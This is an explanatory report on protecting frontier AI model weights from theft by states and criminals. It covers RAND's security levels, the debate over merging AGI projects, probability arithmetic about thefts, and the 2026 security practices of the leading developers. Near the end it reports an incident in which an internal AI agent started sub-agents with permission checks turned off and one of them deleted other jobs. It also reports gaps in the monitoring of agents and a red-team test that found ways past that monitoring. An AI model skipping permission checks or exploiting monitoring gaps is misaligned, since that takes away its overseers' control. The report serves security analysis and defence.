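# Can several AGI projects be secured well enough to prevent weight theft and proliferation?

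## What weight theft is and how protection is graded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and for each model they train, they keep a set of files that hold what it has learned. A foreign intelligence service that copies those files can run the model without having built it. Can governments provide or impose security good enough to protect all of these companies at once, or would one merged project, with one set of files to guard, be safer?

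The number of companies matters because a thief needs only one copy. If four firms protect comparable models well and a fifth protects its own badly, a spy service will target the fifth, and the other four firms' spending on security will have done little to protect the public. The fifth firm cannot recall its model's weights once someone else has them.

### What a stolen file gives the thief

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model computes every answer from them and the user's text. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, has a great many weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a product page for a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, lists 1.65 trillion. They take up about 1.65 terabytes at one byte per weight, or about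 3.3 terabytes at two.

Training such a model takes chips, data and research, and a thief avoids paying for all three. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of the main study on the subject, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These are 2024 prices, and training costs were already climbing quickly.

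The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off customers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that such monitoring weakens once people can download the weights, and the same is true of stolen weights. A stolen copy also runs without the filters on the company's servers. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, or train it for a new purpose such as breaking into networks.

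A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model, and NTIA notes that a large model under heavy use tends to need a commercial data centre. He also needs engineers who can get an unfamiliar system working, and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts connect), although he may be able to infer that from the weights. Above all, he lacks the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a stolen weight file, which gives "immediate, deployable capability", with stolen research methods, which give the capacity to build new models.

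A stolen model also loses its advantage over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. A state that wants to stay at the frontier by theft would therefore have to keep stealing, but a state or terrorist group that wants one particular dangerous capability needs to succeed only once. The second case is more worrying for proliferation, the spread of such capabilities to actors the developer did not choose.

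### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Nearly everyone grades protection on the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US non-profit research organisation RAND (2024). The study is based on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats, the risk from people with legitimate access. It first lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching the weights, and sorts them into nine categories.

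Four of the categories cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials such as passwords, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The rest cover eavesdropping and attacks on networks with no outside connection, physical entry, tampering with suppliers' products, and gaining insiders through bribes, extortion or planted job candidates. Physical entry alone includes seven vectors, ranging from a smuggled portable device to a military takeover.

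RAND included an attack vector only if the researchers found evidence of a real attack that used it, a majority of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The list is broad, and each category can be an independent path to the weights, so money spent on one does not make up for a gap in another, as when a company has a flawless firewall but an administrator takes a bribe.

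RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
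| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: it can likely thwart most professional attempts that are untargeted or of moderate effort. |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources | SL3: it can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. |
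| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure and legal cover | SL4: it can likely thwart most of these standard operations. |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: one could plausibly claim that it thwarts most of these operations. |

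The definitions become more cautious towards the bottom of the table. An SL4 system should stop "most" standard operations by states, but RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 of these a year, so a system could meet the definition and still lose its weights to one such operation. The SL5 definition requires only that a system can plausibly be claimed to provide protection.

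RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it blocks. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that a company would need help from the national security community to reach it. For models that interact with the internet, RAND thought that developing and installing the missing measures against the strongest attackers might take about five years.

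RAND offered the levels as guidelines and explicitly not as a compliance regime, but they have become the common vocabulary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker classes unchanged. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) took the name and idea of the top level from RAND when they drafted detailed requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, describes the RAND levels as "a widely accepted set of standards".

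### What the feasibility figures mean

RAND also asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. The ratings can differ widely between classes. When it announced the study, RAND gave the example of a flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software that trains and runs a model. An amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 per cent chance. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company can defend itself competently against criminals without ever having considered those eight.

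The 80 per cent is the chance that a single state operation succeeds, which RAND defined as achieving a step that directly helps the attacker towards the weights. The chance of stealing the weights may be lower, because a whole theft may need several such steps in a row. RAND also assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, which is less than one would hope to find at a frontier developer. But an attacker who can make many attempts has a better chance overall than in any single operation.

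The scores are expert estimates of probabilities that nobody has measured. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on a minority of the vectors. Their opinions were similar for OC1 to OC3 but varied widely for OC4 and OC5, which cover the state attackers at issue here. The experts disagreed even more about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

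RAND suspects that the estimates are too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known cases would miss the most advanced methods. The scores also describe 2024, and attackers have since begun using AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular. If so, a budget of $1 million will buy more than it did when RAND defined OC3. Many of the defences also rely on encryption, which looks less dependable than it did. Daily Sabah reports that the US National Security Agency has said discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

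### Easier to guard than an idea, harder than most secrets

The size of the files helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A thief has to move the data over a network or on a physical device, and a transfer of that size is hard to hide. Most work with a model does not require reading all of its weights, so the defender can also keep every copy on a few servers and let staff use the model through an interface that never hands over the file.

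Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, offer none of these advantages. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through a conversation at a party. If weights cannot be protected from a given attacker, there is little reason to expect the ideas behind them to be safe.

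Weights are harder to protect than most government and company secrets because they are used constantly and in many settings. An agency can keep a war plan locked in a vault most of the time, but a company earns money from a model by having it answer customers at all hours. IAPS describes the clusters that develop and serve frontier systems as containing hundreds of thousands of chips. RAND counted five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations on a customer's own premises.

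Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but not during processing, because a chip needs readable numbers to do its arithmetic. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate data from the host machine, is meant to protect the weights during processing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production use.

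Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of staff with authorised access falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Even RAND's modest SL2 standard requires that weights stay on servers, but a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops.

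### Three standards of success

"Secure" can mean at least three different things for a frontier developer, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The lowest useful standard, which corresponds to SL3, is stopping criminals, including well-organised syndicates and employees who act on their own. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* similarly describes SL3 as enough to deter cybercriminals, but perhaps not enough to stop a sophisticated government-backed operation.

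Stopping a state's routine operations is harder and corresponds to SL4. The attacker is an intelligence service that has a long list of targets and assigns a team, a year and a budget in the millions to this company. It can intercept communications and place or recruit an employee, and it may have a stock of software flaws that no one else knows about. If the operation fails, the service may well move on to another target.

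SL5 is the level of security needed to stop a state's top-priority operation. The intelligence service wants these particular weights and won't switch to an easier target. It can spend years on the attempt and design tools for the specific building and machines. RAND thinks that even the most capable states run only a handful of operations on this scale. Whether stealing a frontier model's weights would be one of them depends on how much a government believes the model is worth, and that belief can change with a single release.

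A company that says it can withstand "state-level attackers" may mean either of the last two standards. By RAND's figures, the attackers' budgets in those two standards differ by a factor of a hundred.

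## One project or several, the argument and the arithmetic

The main arguments about merging appear in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, and in the long discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note, which was updated in March 2025, as rough. They consider merging all Western AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one, so that a single organisation does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Western" means roughly "American" here, because they assume that no serious developer exists outside the US and China.

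Davidson and Hadshar consider security alongside racing between developers and the concentration of power. They tentatively think that merging projects would do more harm than good because it would put too much power in one place. They reach no verdict on security alone.

### What changes when projects merge

Merging the AGI projects into one would leave fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. The merged project would have a bigger budget than any one company, and Forethought expects it to work closely enough with the US government to use the government's best security. If nothing else changed, the weights would be harder to steal.

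A merger probably would change how foreign governments behave. One that sees the US put everything into a single project may mount a larger operation to steal the results, and may start sooner, leaving the project less time to build its defences. One commenter doubted that early theft would matter much, since a model stolen early would be weaker. Hadshar accepted this, but she wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

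A merged project could also be harder to secure if it is larger. Some openings for an attacker depend on the number of projects, such as separate security systems, while others depend on the number of people and buildings. The same commenter objected that, for a fixed total of staff and money, merging should leave less to attack, because engineers would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three. Hadshar answered with a toy example in which three companies employ 100 people each. If the government merges them to beat China and spends heavily, the merged project might employ 1,000 people instead of 300, and a spy service can try to bribe or deceive any of them. In this example, though, the added risk comes from the extra spending rather than the merger itself.

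The government could also provide strong security to all of the separate projects, or require it by law and leave the companies to pay. Forethought thinks the government would want to do this to keep the weights from China, and that the potential profits from AI would give companies a reason to comply. In a footnote to the LessWrong version, Forethought concedes that such standards might be hard to audit. Research could also make strong security cheaper, which would help separate projects most, because each has to pay for its own.

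Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would be more motivated to steal them, and they can't tell which effect is larger. A merger would probably reduce proliferation, because fewer groups would be able to steal from a well-guarded single project. Davidson and Hadshar are less sure that it would reduce the chance of a Chinese theft, because China is among the most capable attackers and would have the strongest motive.

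### Would a merger provoke a stronger attack?

Forethought doubts the case for merging largely because it claims that one project attracts stronger attacks. A second commenter objected that a thief's interest depends on what the model can do. A merged project with more computing power might reach a given capability sooner, but its model would be worth no more to a thief than the same model at a private company, and the merged project would guard it better. By this argument, merging reduces the chance of theft at a given level of capability.

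Davidson answered that a US government decision to centralise would make China try much harder than if private companies had reached the same capability. Hadshar reasoned that a merger would give China reason to believe that AGI is the one thing that matters and that the US is out to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but thought "motivation" a better word than "incentive", and the note now uses it. The commenter also pointed out that a government might merge the projects to make the technology safe, which would presumably provoke China less. Hadshar agreed that this would make a difference but thought a merger to beat China was far more likely.

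How much a merger would increase China's efforts to steal the weights depends on how hard China would try anyway. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the threat will grow as it becomes clear that superintelligence will decide military competition. He complains that the leading developers measure their security against "random tech startups" rather than key defence projects. If he is right about the threat, a top-priority attack will come whether or not the projects merge, and a merger can only make it come sooner. The security case against merging would then be much weaker. However, both sides are guessing what Beijing would decide, and neither gives an example of a merger changing how hard a foreign intelligence service tried.

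### Can one government protect several projects?

Forethought's preference for several projects assumes that the US government will be able and willing to secure them all. A third commenter doubted this, because "the overall security ends up being that of the weakest link", and added that every extra project with a given capability brings in more people who can leak, through careless talk or spying.

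Hadshar replied that several projects would only have to be secure enough for the risk, wherever that threshold lies, and not as secure as a single project. She agreed that a single project would probably be better protected, though she doubted that it would employ fewer people. She estimated that the US government could provide SL4 security, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects.

She offered no calculation for this figure, and on the same question the note says "we're not experts here". Much also depends on the word "maybe". SL4 is meant to stop most routine operations by states, and SL5 top-priority ones. Responding on LessWrong to a plan that counted weights as secure at SL4 or higher, Asher Brass wrote that we should expect the most capable states to steal weights guarded at SL4 if they make the theft a top priority. Brass found this hard to reconcile with the plan's assumption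 about the number of frontier developers.

SL5 may be out of reach for some time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* notes that some of the components RAND suggests for SL5 do not exist yet, such as hardware security modules specialised for machine learning. RAND's SL5 measures also restrict software to what a developer writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source, and the article suggests that a list of all the software researchers use at one frontier developer would probably be longer than the article itself. Merging projects would do little about missing components, because no government can supply them until someone invents them, and after that five projects could buy them almost as easily as one. Finding enough experienced security staff for five projects would be harder, so a merged project would have a real advantage in staffing.

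Money is the other obstacle. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies have poor incentives to pursue SL5 because it needs years of research and massive investment. The post concludes that the government will probably have to be involved and suggests a public-private partnership, which would not require a merger.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer to arguing for a single project on security grounds. It tentatively favours a coalition of democracies with at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, and its reasons include "an easier time securing the model weights". According to the note, government involvement would probably make security better than it is at private companies, but a project with several governments would probably be harder to secure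 than a purely American one.

Competition strengthens the security case for merging projects. Companies that fear falling behind have less time and money for security measures that slow them down. They also have to sell access to their best models to keep up, whereas a single project could keep its best model on a few isolated machines, where it would be harder to steal. Forethought counts this freedom not to sell as a danger, because it would leave the public without access to the most capable AI.

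However, a merger may not reduce the number of places that hold the weights. The international project would contract development to one or more companies and spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half in the US. Under one proposal in the LessWrong discussion, a single project would do the pre-training, and more than five companies would adapt the model and sell access to it. If those companies hold the weights while they work, a thief would have as many targets as before.

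### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that a thief has probability p₁ of stealing the first project's weights within some period, p₂ of stealing the second's, and so on up to pₙ. If the outcomes are independent, so that success against one project makes success against another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them hold out is the product of the terms (1 − p). The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

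P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Nobody has measured p for any developer, so all the figures below are illustrative.

If four projects each have a 5% risk of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If three of them are better protected, at 2% each, and the fourth is worse, at 20%, that chance rises to 24.7%, although most of the projects are safer. Spending enough to make theft from the three safer projects impossible would lower it only to 20%, whereas bringing the fourth down to 2% would lower it to 7.8%. A government with a limited security budget should therefore spend it on the weakest project first.

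In this example the weakest-link claim slightly understates the danger, since the group's 24.7% is higher than the weakest member's 20%.

The commenter who first put numbers on the question used larger ones, and called them "obviously made up". In this example, a thief has a 50% chance of succeeding against one centralised project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one success rises to 70%. Three projects would be no worse than one only if dividing the effort cut the chance to about 21% or less for each.

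Some designs require a thief to succeed several times. Forethought's 2026 plan would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founding country a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the countries to agree. The plan lists nine likely founders, so a thief would need six parts. If each part had an independent 20% chance of being stolen, the thief would have an 87% chance of getting at least one part but only a 0.3% chance of getting six or more. The scheme is meant to stop the US from seizing the project, but it would also hinder a spy. Like other encryption, it would not protect the weights while the model runs.

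### Two years against a state

The LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, what do we do* is about the point at which AI speeds up AI research tenfold. One commenter argued that developers would then need "state-proof" security, which the commenter defined as an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and roughly equated with SL5.

For a single project, that leaves a 10 to 20% chance of theft. The formula gives the chance for larger numbers of projects, assuming that they are independent and equally well protected:

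| Projects | At least one theft in two years, if each has a 90% chance of holding | The same, if each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |

So even if the government could bring four projects up to this demanding standard, there would be a 34 to 59% chance that a state would steal from at least one of them within two years. For four projects together to be as safe as one project with a 90% chance of avoiding theft, each would need a chance of about 97.4%. Hadshar replies that each project need only be secure enough, but the more projects there are, the more secure each must be.

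The table also shows the risk for intermediate numbers of projects. One of the note's two authors later wrote in the discussion that two projects are probably better than one overall, and two better than six, after conversations that had increased the author's worry about racing. On the 90% figure, six projects give a 47% chance of at least one theft, so going from six to two cuts the risk by 28 percentage points, and going from two to one cuts it by another nine.

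Having to secure a project for longer raises the total risk, just as adding projects does. If the risk is the same in each two-year period, a single project that has to stay secure for eight years runs the same 34 to 59% risk as four projects over two years.

In a comment under *When AI 10x's AI R&D, what do we do*, jbash argued that nobody could get 80% protection for two years if stealing the weights were a "top priority" for the Chinese state, "short of just not creating the target". jbash took the phrase to mean one of the state's three highest priorities of any kind, on a par with keeping itself in power. The first commenter explained that it meant one of the year's three most important cyber operations, which is closer to RAND's top class of attacker. jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file for two years while people were using it.

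jbash had worked in formal security and gave a practical reason as well. Organisations that asked for a high level of assurance would be told what it required, refuse to do it, adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. In jbash's view the isolation and supply-chain requirements of SL5 would meet the same fate. This is one person's experience and not a measurement, but it matches the split among RAND's experts, some of whom thought that no system could seriously hinder such an attack.

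If jbash is right, merging the projects won't prevent the weights from being stolen either. The number of projects makes little difference when p, each project's chance of losing its weights, is close to zero or 100%. Between one project and four equally protected ones, the difference is largest when p is about 37%, because the chance that at least one project loses its weights is then 37% with one project and 84% with four.

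### Where the formula misleads

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because AI developers buy many of the same chips, rent computing from some of the same cloud companies and build on the same free software. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes how an attacker could exploit flaws in a cloud provider's systems or a developer's mistakes in setting them up. A flaw at the provider could expose every developer that rents from it, while a setup mistake exposes only the developer responsible. The post describes human operators as generally the weakest part of a system, and an attacker has to deceive them one company at a time.

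The formula overstates the chance of a theft when projects can fail together. If each of the four projects still has a 5% risk, but a shared flaw that exposes them all has a 2.5% chance of occurring and the rest of each project's risk is independent, the chance of at least one theft drops from 18.5% to 12.1%. If all the risk were shared, it would be 5%, the same as for one project. But a shared flaw also lets a thief choose among all the developers' weights, including the best.

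The formula also assumes a separate, full-strength attack on every project. A thief who mounts only one operation will probably target the weakest project that has a good enough model, so the chance of theft is the highest p in the group. Against such a thief, a weak project raises the risk far more than the formula implies. The chance of theft is 5% for the four equal projects, and would be the same for any number of them, but it is 20% for the uneven group.

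The number of operations to expect depends on the kind of attack. RAND estimates that a leading state can carry out more than 100 routine operations a year, so it could easily target four AI developers at once. It runs only a handful of top-priority operations, and targeting four developers this way would take up most of that capacity. The full formula therefore fits routine espionage better than the top-priority attack that worries people most. A state that failed against one developer could still try the next, but each attempt might take years.

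Some stolen models are also more useful than others. Suppose that one of the three projects at 2% has the leading model and that the project at 20% is a year or two behind. A state that wants the leading model has a 2% chance of getting it. A terrorist group that would settle for any of the four models has a 24.7% chance, if it is as good at stealing them as the state. So the number of projects matters more for proliferation than for the race between the US and China, provided that the weaker models are dangerous too. The commenter who gave the 50% example noted that projects are unlikely to be equally capable. But the case for having several assumes that they are, the commenter said, because a project far behind the leader can't balance the leader's power.

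### How much riskier a merged project may be

Let q be the chance of theft from a merged project, and let n separate projects have the same independent chance p. Merging reduces the chance of theft as long as:

q < 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, the right-hand side is close to n × p, so a merger of four projects can tolerate nearly four times the risk that each one faced before. The margin shrinks as p grows, because no probability can exceed 100%, and shared flaws shrink it further. The last column below again assumes that a shared flaw has probability p/2.

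| Chance of theft from each of four projects | Break-even q, independent failures | Break-even q, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.5% (3.7 times p) | 12.1% (2.4 times p) |
| 10% | 34.4% (3.4 times p) | 23.5% (2.3 times p) |
| 20% | 59.0% (3.0 times p) | 43.8% (2.2 times p) |
| 50% | 93.8% (1.9 times p) | 85.2% (1.7 times p) |

If the thief will mount only one operation whether there are four projects or one, the margin disappears. Merging four equal projects then helps only if the merged project is better protected than each of the four was, by enough to offset any stronger attack it faces.

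For the uneven group, the break-even value with independent failures is 24.7%, about 12 times the risk of each of the three good projects but only 1.2 times the risk of the weak one. A merger would therefore leave plenty of room for added risk from stronger attacks if it raised everyone to the best company's standard, but almost none if it spread the weakest company's habits.

Forethought expects a merged project to have better security, so q would start below p. For the merger to increase the risk of theft, it would have to provoke attacks strong enough to cancel that gain and exceed the margin in the table. A modest increase in the attacker's effort probably wouldn't be enough, but a change in the class of attack could be. Suppose four companies have SL4 security and China attacks each of them with routine operations that have a 5% chance of success. If merging them makes the theft a top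 priority for China while security stays at SL4, Brass's warning applies and q approaches 100%, far above the break-even value of 18.5%. If the top-priority attack was coming anyway, the four separate companies would also lose at least one set of weights, so the merger would not have made security worse.

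## How well the leading developers are protected in 2026

In autumn 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. The information came from two people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

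Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a slightly harsher judgement on the record. Gupta quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considers well below what a company needs against China. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and later served as deputy national security adviser, did not rate the companies but said that they could do a lot more and should "frankly be required to".

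Anthropic answered that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. It did not dispute the grade in that answer. Gupta reports no answer from OpenAI.

Two anonymous sources and one named expert are weak evidence for a distinction as fine as "at" or "just below" SL3. RAND offers its levels as guidelines, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same company. The grade describes how well the companies might resist an attack. It doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model, as the Greek business site newmoney points out in *Financial Times*. The broader claim that neither company can reliably stop a capable state has better support, because Anthropic says the same about itself.

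An older estimate suggests that progress has been slow. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, first author of the SL5 standard, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some others were still much further behind. She was giving her own impression, as the Financial Times' sources presumably were, so we can't use the two estimates to measure how far any company has moved. But her estimate includes the developers furthest behind, who matter most for the weakest-link argument, while the Financial Times' grade covers only two companies.

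### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July and includes an appendix on the security of model weights. The security blog ai.rud.is describes it in detail in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic uses its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 is meant to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping these attackers.

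A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous grade. The two are consistent. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3. Anthropic's claim about its rivals deserves less weight, since the company can't inspect their systems.

Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres, and critics have asked whether those companies' employees count as insiders under ASL-3. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee interpreted the standard as covering partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

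Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try to steal the weights. AI also strengthens attackers faster than it strengthens the company's defences. Finally, Anthropic has been checking its customers more closely and making distillation harder. Both measures make it harder to get unrestricted use of its models without stealing the weights, which makes theft relatively more attractive, according to ai.rud.is.

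The way Anthropic releases its models adds to what a thief could gain. It offers Fable 5 to the public and restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations, but the two models have identical weights. Mythos 5 has stronger offensive cyber abilities in use because Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. A spy who copied the weights from a server for the public model would therefore have the restricted one too. Limiting who may use Mythos 5 reduces misuse by customers, but it does not reduce the number of machines that hold its weights.

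Anthropic also has a model that it plans to use only internally. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary, describes this "Model 2" as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Keeping it internal removes customer-facing servers as a possible route to the weights, but leaves the researchers, their machines and the AI agents that work alongside them.

Those agents have created a new kind of insider risk. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believed the agent had made an honest mistake but could not confirm this because it had not logged the employee's AI use. It has since added controls that would very likely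 have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

No weights were lost in this incident, but it is still a bad sign for a company that needs to stop insiders, because a malicious employee could have directed the same agents. Anthropic monitors much of its agents' work. One system reads all the extended reasoning output from the most common agent set-ups. A second, which also reads the instructions the agents received, covers 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that uses tools. In February and March, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

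### What SL3 asks of a company

On 25 August 2026, RAND published a detailed standard for SL3, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 security controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue from which US federal agencies choose protections for their computer systems. The controls address 31 attack vectors that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND thinks a company could install them step by step within six to twelve months.

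RAND is describing ordinary security work, so a company just below SL3 can start closing the gap without waiting for an invention or a secret briefing. By RAND's estimate, if the company had started on the day RAND published the list, it would finish by August 2027 at the latest. RAND has not yet shown that a frontier developer can meet that schedule, and a developer that keeps adding data centres may find the work slower than RAND expects.

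Anthropic's report lists ten controls that the company already uses. Several have close counterparts in NIST's catalogue, and they give a good idea of how this kind of security affects daily work.

An engineer who wants access to the weights must get a second person's approval. Under generous assumptions, where a spy service has a 5% chance of recruiting any particular employee and its chances with two employees are independent, it has only a 0.25% chance of recruiting a particular pair. In practice, the second person may approve dozens of legitimate requests a week and stop reading them, in which case the spy service needs to recruit only one employee.

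The delay can be a bigger problem than the staff time. Suppose 100 researchers each make two requests a day, and each request takes two people ten minutes. The company loses about 67 working hours a day, or roughly eight full-time employees, which a large developer can afford. But if a researcher waits three hours for a colleague in another time zone, an experiment that would have finished today finishes tomorrow.

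Another control, binary allowlisting, lets a machine run only programs on an approved list. It stops an intruder from installing tools, but it also means researchers can't try a new package until someone has examined it. AI researchers change their software often, so they face this delay much more than an accounts department would.

Anthropic makes staff with powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, so an attacker who hijacks an open session has at most an hour before facing that check. These staff must also use physical security keys and devices the company has authorised. This makes a stolen password of little use by itself, but it also means that an engineer at home can't use an unauthorised laptop to make an urgent repair.

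Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights because the files are so large. A file of 1.65 terabytes, the size given earlier for one large model, takes about 22 minutes to leave over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second it takes about 15 days, which gives the company a much better chance of noticing. The limits also slow down staff who have a legitimate reason to move a large file.

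Anthropic also segments its networks, restricts where staff may store files in the cloud, blocks privileged commands from unapproved locations and monitors centrally for unusual activity. Outsiders cannot tell how well these measures work, because the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. It had a fair reason, since publishing weaknesses would help a thief, but the public can see only which controls Anthropic has installed, not how much of its network each one covers.

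OpenAI has made similar changes. The Financial Times described its tighter rules in July 2025, and Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* mentions fingerprint checks in the offices and more physical security at data centres. The Ukrainian news site Babel adds, in *FT*, that OpenAI keeps much of its own technology on systems with no connection to outside networks. To protect the weights, it also blocks any internet connection that it hasn't specifically approved.

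OpenAI also limits who may know about a project, a practice it calls "information tenting". While it was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. Tenting mainly protects algorithmic insights, but it also makes it harder for a spy to learn which employees are worth approaching. However, researchers may waste time on problems that someone in another tent has already solved.

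These accounts predate the grade at or just below SL3 by more than a year, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI has simply neglected security. A company can install strict controls in its main offices and still fall short because it has not applied them everywhere, as Anthropic's monitoring also shows.

### What the developers have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to apply as its models grow more capable. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from what it would like governments to require of every developer. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 protections across its models. For the whole industry, it recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4).

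thezvi objects that if Anthropic thinks the industry needs SL4 to keep the world safe, then anything less at Anthropic is insufficient by its own reasoning. The company has not promised to meet the industry recommendation if its rivals don't. Nor, in thezvi's reading, is anything else in the policy a firm commitment, because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes.

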